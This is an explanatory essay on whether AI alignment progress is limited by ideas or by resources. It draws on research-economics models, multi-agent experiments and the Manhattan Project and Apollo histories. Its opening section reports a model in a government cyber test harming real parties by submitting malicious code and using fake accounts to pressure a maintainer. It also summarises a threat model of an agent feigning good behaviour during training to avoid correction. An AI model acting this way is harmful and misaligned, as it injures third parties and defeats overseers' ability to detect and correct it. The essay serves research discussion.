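# Is AI alignment limited by missing ideas or by resources? What past research programs suggest

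## What alignment is, and why the kind of difficulty matters

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. The field dates from about 2001, and its central problem is still open. Researchers disagree about how hard the remaining work will be. They also disagree about whether more money and people would speed it up or whether it depends on an idea that nobody has had yet. The difference matters because a government can pay for another thousand researchers but has no way to order a missing idea, and if one is missing, those researchers may make little difference to when the problem is solved.

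### A failure in a current system, and a feared one

Developers train a modern AI model on a great deal of text, then reward it for good answers and completed tasks, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. The resulting model mostly does what they wanted, and alignment research deals with the cases where it does not.

A clear example came from a July 2026 test in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured how well Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, could break into computers. The model's task was to get a protected piece of data out of a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it did in all its cyber tests at the time, and that the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs,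 the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, AISI (2026) reported, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then reran the scenario in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). In its written reasoning, the model often concluded that its targets were part of the exercise, for reasons that did not hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar but weaker results. Ignorance doesn't explain this behaviour, because the model could give the right answer about harm and still carry out the attack.

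The feared failure is harder to catch. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) starts from the commercial value of models that can handle long real-world tasks, such as running a company. Training on such tasks rewards a model for gathering money and influence, because these help with almost any long-range goal. Hubinger argues that enough of this training would produce an agent that consistently pursues long-term goals, and that most such agents, whatever their goals, would have a reason to behave well during training, since developers would change them if they behaved badly. The developers would then see only good behaviour, and further training would not change the agent's goals. If the system were also smarter than its overseers, they could no longer reliably tell from a record of its actions whether something was wrong. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic and wrote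 some months before the AISI test, thinks most current models are pretty well aligned and that developers have not yet really met this problem.

### Olah's scale

Much of the argument about difficulty refers to a graph by Chris Olah, also of Anthropic, which has five labels running from easy to hard. "Trivial" means alignment takes almost no work beyond ordinary development. "Steam engine" refers to a machine engineers improved by long trial and repair, after many boilers had exploded. "Apollo" is the American program that put people on the Moon, an enormous effort toward a goal whose basic physics engineers already knew. "P versus NP" is an open question in theoretical computer science about whether a computer can quickly find a solution to any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates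 it with a Sudoku puzzle, which can be painstaking to solve but takes seconds to check. "Impossible" means no amount of work or ingenuity would be enough.

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* divides the same range more finely. At the easy end, the main dangers are reckless developers, misuse and institutional mistakes. The technical problems get harder through the middle levels, and at the far end alignment is probably impossible in practice.

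Olah's labels are open to interpretation. Dearnaley (2026), in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes "steam engine" to cover only the safety work, since people had fairly effective engines for quite a while before they had safe ones. Reading the axis as a count of working hours, with each label standing for a bigger job than the last, works only as far as Apollo.

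### Resource-limited and insight-limited problems

A problem is *resource-limited* if giving a research program more money, staff or computing power, say twice as much, would make it finish much earlier. A problem is *insight-limited* if solving it depends on an idea nobody has had yet, so that the same increase would change the finish date only slightly or by an amount nobody could forecast.

An invented example shows why it matters that ideas arrive unpredictably. Suppose a job takes 40,000 person-years of full-time work, which people can divide freely among themselves. Two thousand people would finish it in 20 years, and four thousand would finish it in ten. Now suppose the job depends on one idea, and each year there is a one-in-20 chance that somebody has it. The average wait is again 20 years. Doubling the staff doesn't shorten the wait if the new people all pursue approaches that cannot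 lead to the idea. If they do double the yearly chance, to one in ten, the average wait falls to ten years, but there is still about a 12 percent chance that nobody has had the idea after 20, so the funder cannot plan around a completion date.

These definitions rely on a comparison nobody can observe, because a research program runs only once, with the resources it actually had. They also depend on the starting point. Almost any problem with two people working on it would go faster with 20, so the conclusion that more resources would help is useful only if we know the starting level and the size of the increase.

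They also need a finish line, which is harder to state for alignment than it was for the Moon landing. *Ten Levels* treats the problem as keeping the best available methods ahead of what the newest models require, and a more capable model may require more. The definition of alignment given above is demanding because it requires methods that work on systems more capable than their overseers. Success with present models would be progress toward that goal, but people disagree about how much.

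### Size is a separate matter

Dearnaley tried to put numbers on Olah's labels by estimating how many person-years each job took, or has taken so far.

| Job | Period | Person-years | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | about 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 | reasonably safe by 1900 |
| Rocketry through Apollo | 1903–1972 | about 3.5 million | finished |
| P versus NP | since 1971 | 3,000–6,000 so far | open |
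| AI safety and alignment | since 2001 | 3,600–27,000 so far | open |

P versus NP ranks above Apollo on the scale, even though Apollo and the rocketry behind it took roughly 600 to 1,200 times as much work, so the upper end of the scale measures something other than effort. Dearnaley thinks that beyond Apollo it measures how much a problem needs the kind of shift in basic ideas that is hard to speed up with money and people.

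The small total for P versus NP does not establish this by itself, because a million more person-years might have solved the problem. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, points to better evidence: three proven barriers, each of which rules out a whole family of proof techniques. Mathematicians working within those families will not settle the question, however many there are and however long they work, because it requires a method from outside them.

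The label may not keep its meaning for long. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recounts that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which specialists had treated since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the conjecture itself. Two days after the release, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". If AI systems do find one soon, a problem used to illustrate the limits of money and staff will have been solved by machines that money can buy. On Olah's scale, the label still means a problem that nobody knew how to speed up, as it did for people who read the graph before these events.

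Within a single project, too, the amount of labour a step takes doesn't show what kind of difficulty it poses, and a step that takes a few percent of the labour can hold up everything that depends on it. In the steam engine estimate, the science of thermodynamics accounts for 500 to 1,200 person-years and boiler inspectors for 10,000 to 20,000. Dearnaley remarks that inventing a new area of physics "wasn't even the time-consuming part". But engineers could not have done the job well without most of that physics, and more inspectors would not have produced it.

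### How far to trust the numbers

These are Fermi estimates, rough calculations from a chain of plausible guesses, and language models made many of them. Dearnaley used Anthropic's Claude Opus for the figures on steam engines, rocketry and P versus NP, and both Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT for alignment. Both models used the same published count of safety researchers plus their own searches, but one Claude estimate was 5,300 to 8,700 person-years and one ChatGPT estimate was 12,000 to 26,000. Dearnaley found no clear reason for the gap, so the published range runs from the lowest minimum to the highest maximum, and it also includes some work on the theory of how models learn.

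The steam engine table's note on boiler inspectors gives 500 to 1,500 of them over 45 years. That comes to 22,500 to 67,500 person-years, more than double the figure entered in the table. The two are consistent only if those headcounts describe the end of the period and the average was much lower.

The rows also count different things. The steam engine figure covers only safety work, while the rocketry figure covers all the engineering, because Dearnaley saw no good way to separate the safety part. And a person-year in 1850 is not equivalent to one in 2026, when researchers have better tools and can read a colleague's results the day they appear.

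Errors of this size make only some comparisons unreliable. The ranges for alignment and steam engine safety overlap, so a claim that one has had more work than the other is unreliable. But even if the estimate for P versus NP were ten times too low and the one for Apollo ten times too high, Apollo would still have had at least five times as much work.

The essay's most quotable estimate, that alignment is about 10 percent done, is less certain than any of these figures, and Dearnaley calls it a gut feeling. It comes from comparing alignment today with the older fields after a similar amount of work. At 10,000 person-years, roughly the middle of the range for alignment, steam engine safety had reached the 1880s and was close to done, while rocketry had reached about 1950 and was still working from captured German V-2 missiles. To Dearnaley, alignment looks less complete than steam safety was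 at that point but further along than rocketry. Leaving out the laborious detailed work, Dearnaley puts the figure at perhaps 20 percent, and certainly not 40. If 10 percent is right, the whole job would take around 100,000 person-years, several times as much work as steam engine safety and about a thirty-fifth as much as Apollo.

Giving a percentage like that implies that alignment is limited by resources, because it assumes we know roughly what work remains, as we normally do with such problems. If alignment instead depends on an unknown idea, much of the work so far may turn out to have been preliminary exploration, and the fraction completed has no clear meaning. Dearnaley acknowledges this about the opposing view, but doubts that view without claiming to rule it out.

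### Too few people, or too little will

Two other shortages can look like a missing idea. One is a lack of skilled people. A program may have money it cannot spend well because few candidates know the subject and training them takes years. Paying for training still brings a solution sooner, but the effect is delayed, so the problem is limited by resources. When an idea is missing, the trained people are already in place but do not know what to try. P versus NP has some of both problems. Dearnaley notes that very few people are qualified or motivated to work on it. In alignment, the number of people who want to enter the field, at least, has grown quickly. Applications to MATS, a program that trains new alignment researchers, rose from 460 for summer 2023 to more than 1,220 a year later, and Dearnaley thinks funding limits the field's growth more than a lack of candidates or mentors does.

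The other is a lack of will to apply solutions that already exist. The essay *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that people could fail at even an easy alignment problem, given how seriously developers now take it. Hubinger also allows for failure in the easy world, though he does not expect it and thinks it would be particularly embarrassing. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". His remark covers two kinds of effort that a funder would want to separate. Trying harder can mean paying for more research, which produces a solution sooner if the problem is resource-limited. It can also mean that companies and governments accept the expense and delay of using methods they already have, in which case the solution has already been found and more research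 funding will not bring it sooner.

The AISI incident is a partial example. Cutting a test system off from the internet is an old precaution, and AISI has since stopped leaving access on by default, which took a decision and some engineering. Getting a model to refrain from an attack that it can itself describe as harmful is a different problem, and AISI can't solve it by changing its test procedures.

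## How research time depends on staff, money and the order of steps

Whether a problem is resource-limited or insight-limited depends on how far its finish date moves when staff or money changes. An equation from growth economics that relates research effort to technical progress gives a first estimate of how far it moves. The equation accounts for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find, but not for steps that can't start until others finish, which can matter just as much.

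### The idea production function

The equation is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

A is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors that fit on a given area of a computer chip, and dA/dt is the rate at which A rises. L is the amount of research effort, and δ is a scaling constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes duplication of effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if it is 0, adding researchers has no effect. Between 0 and 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress because some of the newcomers repeat what colleagues are already doing, which economists call "stepping on toes".

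The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect the next one. If φ is 1, a fixed staff raises the level of technology by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, the percentage falls as the field advances, because researchers found the easy improvements first. If φ is below zero, even the absolute gains shrink. Tadepalli (2026) writes this exponent as 1 − β in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, so a larger β means ideas get harder to find more quickly. One of Tadepalli's examples is that AI developers once got an easy gain by removing duplicated text from their training data, a discovery nobody can make again.

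*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) looked for falling output per researcher across industries, products and firms. Its best-known result concerns Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. By the time of the study, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Companies hired the extra researchers and the doublings continued at a rising cost, so the steep fall in output per researcher doesn't make chip density a problem limited by missing ideas.

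Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.1 for the whole economy between 1930 and 2015, assuming that researchers never duplicate each other's work. At that value, each doubling of the level of technology multiplies the research effort needed for a given percentage of growth by 2^3.1, or about 8.6. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) redoes the estimate with a λ of 0.75 and gets a β of 2.4.

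Both pairs of values fit the same history. When research effort grows steadily, the growth rate of technology settles at λ/β times the growth rate of effort. Effort grew by about 4.3 percent a year over the period, so the two pairs imply similar technology growth, at 1.4 and 1.3 percent a year. But if the number of researchers doubled overnight, the rate of progress would double under the first pair and rise by only 68 percent under the second. Long-run data are therefore fairly informative about the ratio of λ to β but much less so about λ itself, which is the number a funder needs.

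To see why a funder needs it, suppose a job consists of raising A from its present level to some target with a fixed staff. Dividing both sides of the equation by A^φ and integrating over time gives a duration proportional to 1/L^λ. The value of φ affects how long the job is, but not the fraction of that time that extra staff would save. For a job that would take the present staff 20 years, the savings look like this:

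| λ | Years with twice the staff | Years with ten times the staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 11.9 | 3.6 |
| 0.6 | 13.2 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 16.2 | 10 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 |

Good measurements of λ for AI research are hard to find. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden use 0.6 in their 2025 Forethought analysis, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, but say they know of no good evidence about the value. They then halve it to 0.3 because they assume that thinking accounts for only half of progress in AI software and computing power for experiments accounts for the rest. On those numbers, 30 times as many researchers with the same computers would make progress about 2.8 times as fast. If researchers instead each thought 30 times as fast, progress would be about 5.5 times as fast, because a faster thinker does not duplicate anyone's work. Forethought allows a range of 0.15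 to 0.6 for the combined exponent, so ten times the staff could make progress anywhere from 1.4 to 4 times as fast.

We know a little more about how quickly ideas in AI get harder to find. Tadepalli collects estimates of how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time cumulative research on it doubles. The central estimates range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Tadepalli's own is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. The comparable figure for the whole economy is about 0.32, though it rests on a different measure of progress. Research on AI software has been productive. None of these estimates covers alignment, which has no agreed measure of progress, comparable to chip density, to use as A.

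### When some steps cannot overlap

As long as λ is above zero, the equation allows any rate of progress, given enough people. In 2022, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, described a toy model without this feature. The model assumes that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people help.

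With 40 people, four take one long piece each and the other 36 do the 900 person-years of divisible work. Both groups finish after 25 years. With 184 people, 180 finish the divisible work in five years, but the other four still need 25 years for the long pieces, so the extra 144 people don't shorten the project.

Below 40 people, adding staff does speed up the same problem. Going from 20 people to 40 cuts the time from 50 years to 25, as it would if the problem were limited only by resources, but going from 40 to 80 saves nothing. A funder who had seen the first doubling succeed would have had good reason to pay for the second.

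The general rule, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, is that the share of a job that has to run in sequence limits how much extra processors can speed it up. If a tenth of the work is sequential, the job can go at most ten times as fast. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to work that people do with AI, treating the novel part of a task as the sequential share. In Soares's numbers, a tenth of the total is serial, but the greatest possible speed-up is 40 times, because the four long pieces can run side by side and the longest unbroken chain is only 25 years out of 1,000. If each of the four had to wait for the one before, the chain would be 100 years long, and the work would take that long with either ten people or ten thousand.

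The toy model also leaves out the time people spend coordinating. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Brooks's law, from software engineering, under which the communication needed grows with the square of the team's size. A team of 40 has 780 pairs of people who might need to talk to each other, and a team of 184 has almost 17,000. In practice, the team of 184 might well finish after the team of 40.

Soares used the model to answer researchers who advance AI capabilities and alignment together and think the trade is worthwhile. Suppose artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever human minds can, is 26 years away, and the alignment work that must be done in sequence takes 25 years. Research that brings AGI two years closer leaves only 24 years, so the sequential work would not be finished in time, even if the same research completed all 900 person-years of the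 work that can be divided among people.

The argument depends on the 25-year figure, which Soares picked for illustration. He thinks it is, if anything, optimistic, because in his reading of the history of mathematics and physics, new concepts have often had to wait for a new generation of researchers. The model doesn't include the reason a piece of work takes 25 years, which makes a large difference to how much faster thinking would help. If one person has to think something through, a mind 30 times as fast would need ten months. But if the work is a series of experiments that each depend on the result of the last, faster thinking shortens only the time between them.

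### Searching along separate paths

In Soares's toy model, the finish date is late but entirely predictable. Searching for an unknown idea is less orderly, because several people can look in different places and nobody can tell in advance who will find it.

Soares argued in 2023 that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". If they did, four times as many highly skilled people would finish in about a quarter of the time. Instead, he sees each new person with a strong sense of how to proceed head off in a new direction. Assistants and operational support might double the speed of one such leader, but the leaders don't speed each other up. Soares reports that he tried several ways to change this and failed.

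He imagines a field in which each of these directions would lead to a solution after exactly 30 years of study. The solution then arrives 30 years after the first person starts, whether two people are searching or 200. He concedes that real paths differ in length and that more people would help at least a little. How much they help depends on how the lengths vary. The expected waits below show this for three cases in which a single path takes 30 years on average.

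| Independent paths | Every path takes exactly 30 years | Lengths spread evenly from 20 to 40 years | Same chance of success every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 26.7 | 15 |
| 4 | 30 | 24 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 30 | 21.8 | 3 |
| 100 | 30 | 20.2 | 0.3 |

The wait for a solution is the length of the quickest path. If lengths are spread evenly between 20 and 40 years, the expected length of the quickest of n paths is 20 + 20/(n + 1) years, which is always more than 20. The right-hand column uses an exponential distribution, in which the chance of success is the same every year, as in the earlier example of a missing idea. A researcher who has spent ten years on a path is then no closer to success than at the start, and the expected wait is 30/n years.

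In that last case, four researchers finish in a quarter of the time one would take, as if they had divided the job, although they may never have spoken. So Soares could be right that alignment researchers don't speed each other up and still be wrong about how adding them changes the finish date. His conclusion also requires the paths to be about equally long, and the lack of collaboration he observed is not evidence about their lengths.

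The exponential case is too optimistic, though, because it implies that almost one path in ten leads to a solution within three years, including the time a newcomer spends learning the subject. A more believable version might require 15 years of study, followed by a wait that averages another 15. One researcher would still take 30 years on average. With four researchers, the first success would come after an average of just under 19 years, and with ten, after 16.5. Adding researchers shortens the wait but not the study, so expanding the group beyond ten could save at most another 1.5 years on average.

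This is also a problem for the growth equation, which uses the same λ at every scale. When path lengths range from 20 to 40 years, going from one path to ten shortens the wait about as much as a λ of 0.14 would, but going from ten to 100 shortens it only as much as a λ of 0.03 would. An estimate of λ from a small field could therefore be badly wrong for a large one.

Some paths presumably lead nowhere. Suppose each takes exactly 30 years, as in Soares's illustration, but has only a one-in-ten chance of ending in a solution. Adding researchers still can't bring the date forward, but ten researchers on different paths raise the chance of having a solution after 30 years from 10 percent to 65 percent, which would be well worth the money. That figure assumes the paths are independent. If the whole field shares a mistaken assumption, or the searchers are copies of one AI model with the same blind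 spots, ten paths may offer little more chance of success than one. Soares similarly worries that the first generation of researchers in a field may be unable to see the workable paths, because only people who grew up with the earlier failures can see them.

### A ceiling on useful effort

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has a model in which the limit on parallel work can change. His paper *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) starts from a difference between research and manufacturing. A company that doubles all its inputs can make twice as many goods by doing the same thing twice, but two research teams that make the same discovery have made only one discovery. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks,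 have people do them at the same time and combine the results.

At any given time, there is a limit to how much adding researchers can speed up research. Trammell imagines engineers trying to raise the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once, and more engineers could contribute. The simulator is an example of what Trammell calls *parallelization technology*. Useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the most that this technology can absorb.

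A hypothetical program with 1,000 researchers and the means to keep 4,000 busy can double its staff twice and get the full benefit. A third doubling, to 8,000, adds nothing. If the program's tools and organisation then improve by 10 percent a year, useful effort grows at the same rate, and further hiring makes no difference.

Trammell is mainly concerned with what happens once AI systems do AI research and the number of effective researchers starts to multiply. There are three cases.

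- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, it never gets in the way, and the forecasts of the standard growth models stand.
- If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than technology itself, progress still speeds up explosively, only later and less steeply.
- If it rises just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without setting off a continuing acceleration.

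Trammell thinks that for most of history the ceiling rose quickly enough that a shortage of research effort was usually the tighter limit. This supports the view that money will help, at least for programs of the size run so far.

To measure the ceiling, Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train, and comparing how far they get in a fixed period. The period is fixed because a longer run would use up the easy improvements, and slower progress could then mean either that the agents were getting in each other's way or that the remaining problem was harder. The experiment would show the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how much that size changes with better coordination tools.

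Several groups ran experiments of roughly this kind in 2026. In *Agensh* (2026), agents had six hours to reproduce pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. One agent's version passed 33.89 percent of the tests, 128 agents reached 50.94 percent and 1,024 reached 55.06 percent. The times are more useful here than the final scores. With eight agents, the program had passed 30 percent of the tests by the 90-minute check, with 32 agents by the 60-minute check and with 128 by the 30-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents reached 30 percent about three times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.4. This estimate is coarse because the checks were half an hour apart.

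Rebuilding a program that already exists doesn't require a new idea. The closest thing to Trammell's proposal is one of four tasks in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), in which agents try to improve the training of a small chatbot. Four agents in parallel did no better on it than one. On another task, from a programming contest, four agents improved the average best score by 21 percent, but they gained only 1.2 percent more over the second half of their budget. The chatbot result covers one task and only four agents, and it doesn't show why the extra agents didn't help. They may all have tried the same things, or each improvement may have depended on the one before. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing which past improvements to such a model work without the earlier ones. Different people could have found the improvements that work alone at the same time,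 while the rest had to come in order.

Better organisation seems to raise the limit on what a group of agents can achieve. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents wrote low-level programs for graphics chips. Those that shared their results and took on specialised roles produced programs that ran in 1.9 to 27.5 percent less time than those written by agents working independently. Agents that shared results without taking on roles did worse than agents that did both in all seven comparisons. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, however, agents' progress levelled off even when they could communicate. All of these tasks are scored automatically, so the results have limited relevance to the parts of alignment that nobody can score.

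*AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula for how the performance of AI research agents depends on their number and on running time, with diminishing returns to both. The formula assumes that, for any fixed amount of time, the score approaches 100 percent as the number of agents grows without limit. It may describe the data well over the range tested, but it could not detect a ceiling on what more agents can achieve in a fixed time. Soares and Trammell dispute its assumption that enough agents can always make up for a lack of time.

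### Where the disagreement lies

People who disagree about whether alignment needs more effort or a new idea could still agree on the amount of work. Under the previous section's guess that the whole job might take 100,000 person-years and that a tenth of it is done, 90,000 remain. If that work divides freely, 4,500 people would finish it in 20 years and 45,000 in two. If it contains one 25-year chain of steps that must be done in order, like those in Soares's toy model, either workforce would take 25 years.

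Anyone who expects a large increase in funding to bring the date forward is therefore assuming that λ stays well above zero as the field grows and that no chain of dependent steps is very long. Those who expect to wait for an idea mainly dispute the second assumption. Many of them also doubt that separate searches are independent, or that any of the paths is short. Both sides could accept that ideas are getting harder to find, because a high β increases the amount of work without changing the fraction of the time that extra people save.

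Trammell's ceiling matters most to people who think alignment research mainly lacks ways to check results. If researchers can produce candidate solutions faster than anyone can judge them, the rate of checking sets the ceiling, and hiring more people to produce candidates only adds to the backlog.

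## Programs that money and staff completed: the atomic bomb, Apollo and the human genome

Advocates of large research programs usually point to three that worked. The United States tested an atomic bomb two and a half years after deciding to build full-size factories for it. The country landed people on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy promised to, and it led the international group that finished sequencing the human genome in 2003, two years ahead of schedule.

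| | Atomic bomb | Apollo | Human genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large funding begins | December 1942 | May 1961 | October 1990 |
| Cost | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion | $2.7 billion (1991 dollars) |
| Staff | about 130,000 at the peak | about 400,000 at the peak | more than 2,800 researchers in all |
| Date promised | first half of 1945 | end of 1969 | 2005 |
| Date achieved | July 1945 | July 1969 | April 2003 |

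Stine's (2009) Congressional Research Service report, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, puts the cost of the bomb at $22 billion and Apollo at $98 billion in 2008 dollars. Each program cost about 0.4 percent of US GDP in its most expensive year.

One way to test whether money was all a program needed is to imagine spending it ten years earlier. If the program would have failed then, it lacked something else, which must have been found in the meantime. The test is imperfect because early money might have produced the missing piece. The result can therefore depend on whether we imagine the money going to a crash program to build the final product or to the underlying science.

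### The atomic bomb

Ten years before the atomic bomb program received large-scale funding, nobody knew how to begin building a bomb. Physicists in the early 1930s broke up atomic nuclei by firing charged particles at them, and hit a nucleus about once in a million tries. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the nucleus, called the hope of getting useful power this way "moonshine", and Einstein and Niels Bohr agreed with him, according to the US Department of Energy's official history, *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010). A bomb program then would have spent its money on larger particle accelerators, which would not have led to a bomb.

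The missing discovery was fission. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium struck by neutrons splits into two much lighter elements, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the split releases a great deal of energy. Enrico Fermi had split uranium in Rome in 1934 without realising it. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but almost nobody followed this up. More money for nuclear chemistry in 1934 might well have brought the discovery forward by a few years, but Fermi missed fission because he expected to find something else, and a larger budget would not necessarily have changed that.

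Fission made a bomb conceivable, but physicists thought it would need an impractical amount of uranium. Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, had published a formula for the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that keeps a runaway reaction going, but had not put numbers into it. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Otto Frisch asked him around February 1940 what would happen with a large sample of pure uranium-235, the rare form that makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium. They calculated that about one pound would be enough for a bomb, according to the Linda Hall Library. The estimate was far too low, but their reasoning was sound. By the summer of 1941, a British committee had put the amount at ten kilograms and estimated that a bomb could be ready in about two years.

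Two people using a formula came up, at almost no cost, with the idea that made the bomb an engineering problem. The American government's first spending on uranium research, in February 1940, was $6,000.

By the time President Roosevelt approved $500 million in December 1942, Fermi had produced a controlled chain reaction in Chicago, and chemists had made a speck of plutonium, a second possible bomb material. But estimates of how much material a bomb would need were still reliable only to within a factor of ten. Leslie Groves, the general in charge, wanted the chemical company DuPont to build the plutonium plants, but DuPont thought the chances of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 were low. Stine cites an early cost estimate of $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The final cost was about 15 times as large.

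Much of that money went to separating uranium-235 from the common form of uranium. The two are chemically identical and differ only slightly in weight. One method bent a beam of uranium atoms with a magnet, so that the lighter ones curved more sharply and landed in a separate collector. It worked in the laboratory in 1940, but so slowly that a single machine would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram. This was a clear case of a problem limited by resources, because the method was known and only had to be scaled up. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, needed so much copper for its magnets that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead.

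In May 1942 the planners of the atomic bomb project had four candidate methods, three for separating uranium and one for making plutonium in a reactor. They could not tell which would work best, so they recommended pursuing all four at once. They dropped the centrifuge that November, when its parts kept failing. Work on gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through a very fine barrier, went on for two years before anyone could make a barrier that worked. The plant that separated uranium with magnets broke down as soon as it started. In 1944 the project revived thermal diffusion, a fifth method that officials had turned down in 1940, and Groves gave the contractor 90 days to bring a plant into operation. Oak Ridge eventually passed partly enriched uranium from one process to the next. A funder who had backed only the favourite at any point before 1944 would probably have had to wait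 longer for a bomb.

A program that money can finish may still run slower for lack of an idea, and paying for several methods did not guarantee the best one. In a discussion under van Merwijk's *Manhattan project for aligned AI* (2022), a commenter argues that a better centrifuge design would have finished the job a year sooner, and that all it lacked was a clever innovation, which engineers made after the war. The estimate of a year comes from a novelist, so it deserves little weight, but centrifuges did become the preferred method.

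The Manhattan Project also saved time by spending money to overlap steps that engineers normally take in order. Industrial chemists would build a small pilot plant and use what they learned to design the full one. Groves skipped the pilot plant for uranium and froze designs before the research was finished, accepting that this would mean shutdowns and constant repairs. Some steps that seem necessary may therefore be ordinary caution, and a sponsor who will tolerate waste can shorten the sequence.

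Other steps could not overlap, and one of them caused the crisis of 1944. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons, had planned to use the same mechanism for both uranium and plutonium, firing one piece into another as in a gun. Glenn Seaborg, who had identified plutonium, warned that plutonium made in a reactor would contain a second form of the element, whose stray neutrons would set off the reaction too early. Nobody could measure the effect until the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge had run for some months and supplied samples. The results ruled out the plutonium gun, and on 17 July 1944 the laboratory stopped work on it. That left no workable design for a plutonium bomb, although the reactors being built at enormous expense at Hanford, Washington, would soon start producing plutonium.

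The alternative was implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. Seth Neddermeyer had been testing this with little attention and poor results, while most of the ordnance staff worked on the guns. Late in 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann visited and suggested a faster, more even compression that would also need less plutonium. When the gun failed, the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, reorganised it around implosion. The laboratory tested an implosion bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, one day short of a year after the decision to abandon the gun.

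This problem was conceptual, because more work on the gun would not have solved it, and people inside a crash program solved it on a deadline. That suggests money can help even when an idea is missing. But somebody had already thought of implosion and had been working on it for more than a year when the laboratory needed it. If no one had proposed it, the extra people might have had nothing to build. The staff could also test each version to see whether the squeeze was even. The uranium bomb did not depend on implosion. In August 1944 Groves promised one by 1 August 1945, and he delivered it.

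Other countries' efforts provide a rough check, because physicists everywhere read about fission in 1939. Britain made the crucial calculation but could not afford the factories during the war. Shortages held back Japan's effort. Germany was little nearer a bomb in 1945 than in 1939, and the Soviet Union tested its first in 1949. Ord (2022) sets out scientific, engineering and political requirements for a bomb and gives examples of nations that failed to meet them. The comparison is imperfect because German scientists made technical misjudgments as well as lacking support, and Soviet scientists had help from a spy at Los Alamos. Still, the idea was widely known, and the country that spent the most finished four years before any other. After 1940 the date of the first bomb depended mainly on resources, whereas in 1932 it had depended on a discovery.

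### Apollo

When President Kennedy asked Congress on 25 May 1961 for a Moon landing before the decade was out, the United States had made only one human spaceflight, which lasted fifteen minutes. Hansen (1995) writes in *Enchanted Rendezvous* that Robert Gilruth, who led NASA's human spaceflight group, was "aghast" when he heard the speech on an aircraft radio. NASA had not yet decided how to get to the Moon and back.

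It did have the theory, which was almost 60 years old. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the rocket equation in 1903:

Δv = u ln(m₀/m₁)

Δv is the change in speed a rocket can achieve, u is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass with fuel and m₁ is its mass without it. Because of the logarithm, each further gain in speed multiplies the starting mass. Anyone with the equation could work out roughly how large a Moon rocket had to be. Engineers were also adapting long-range missiles built for nuclear warheads to carry astronauts.

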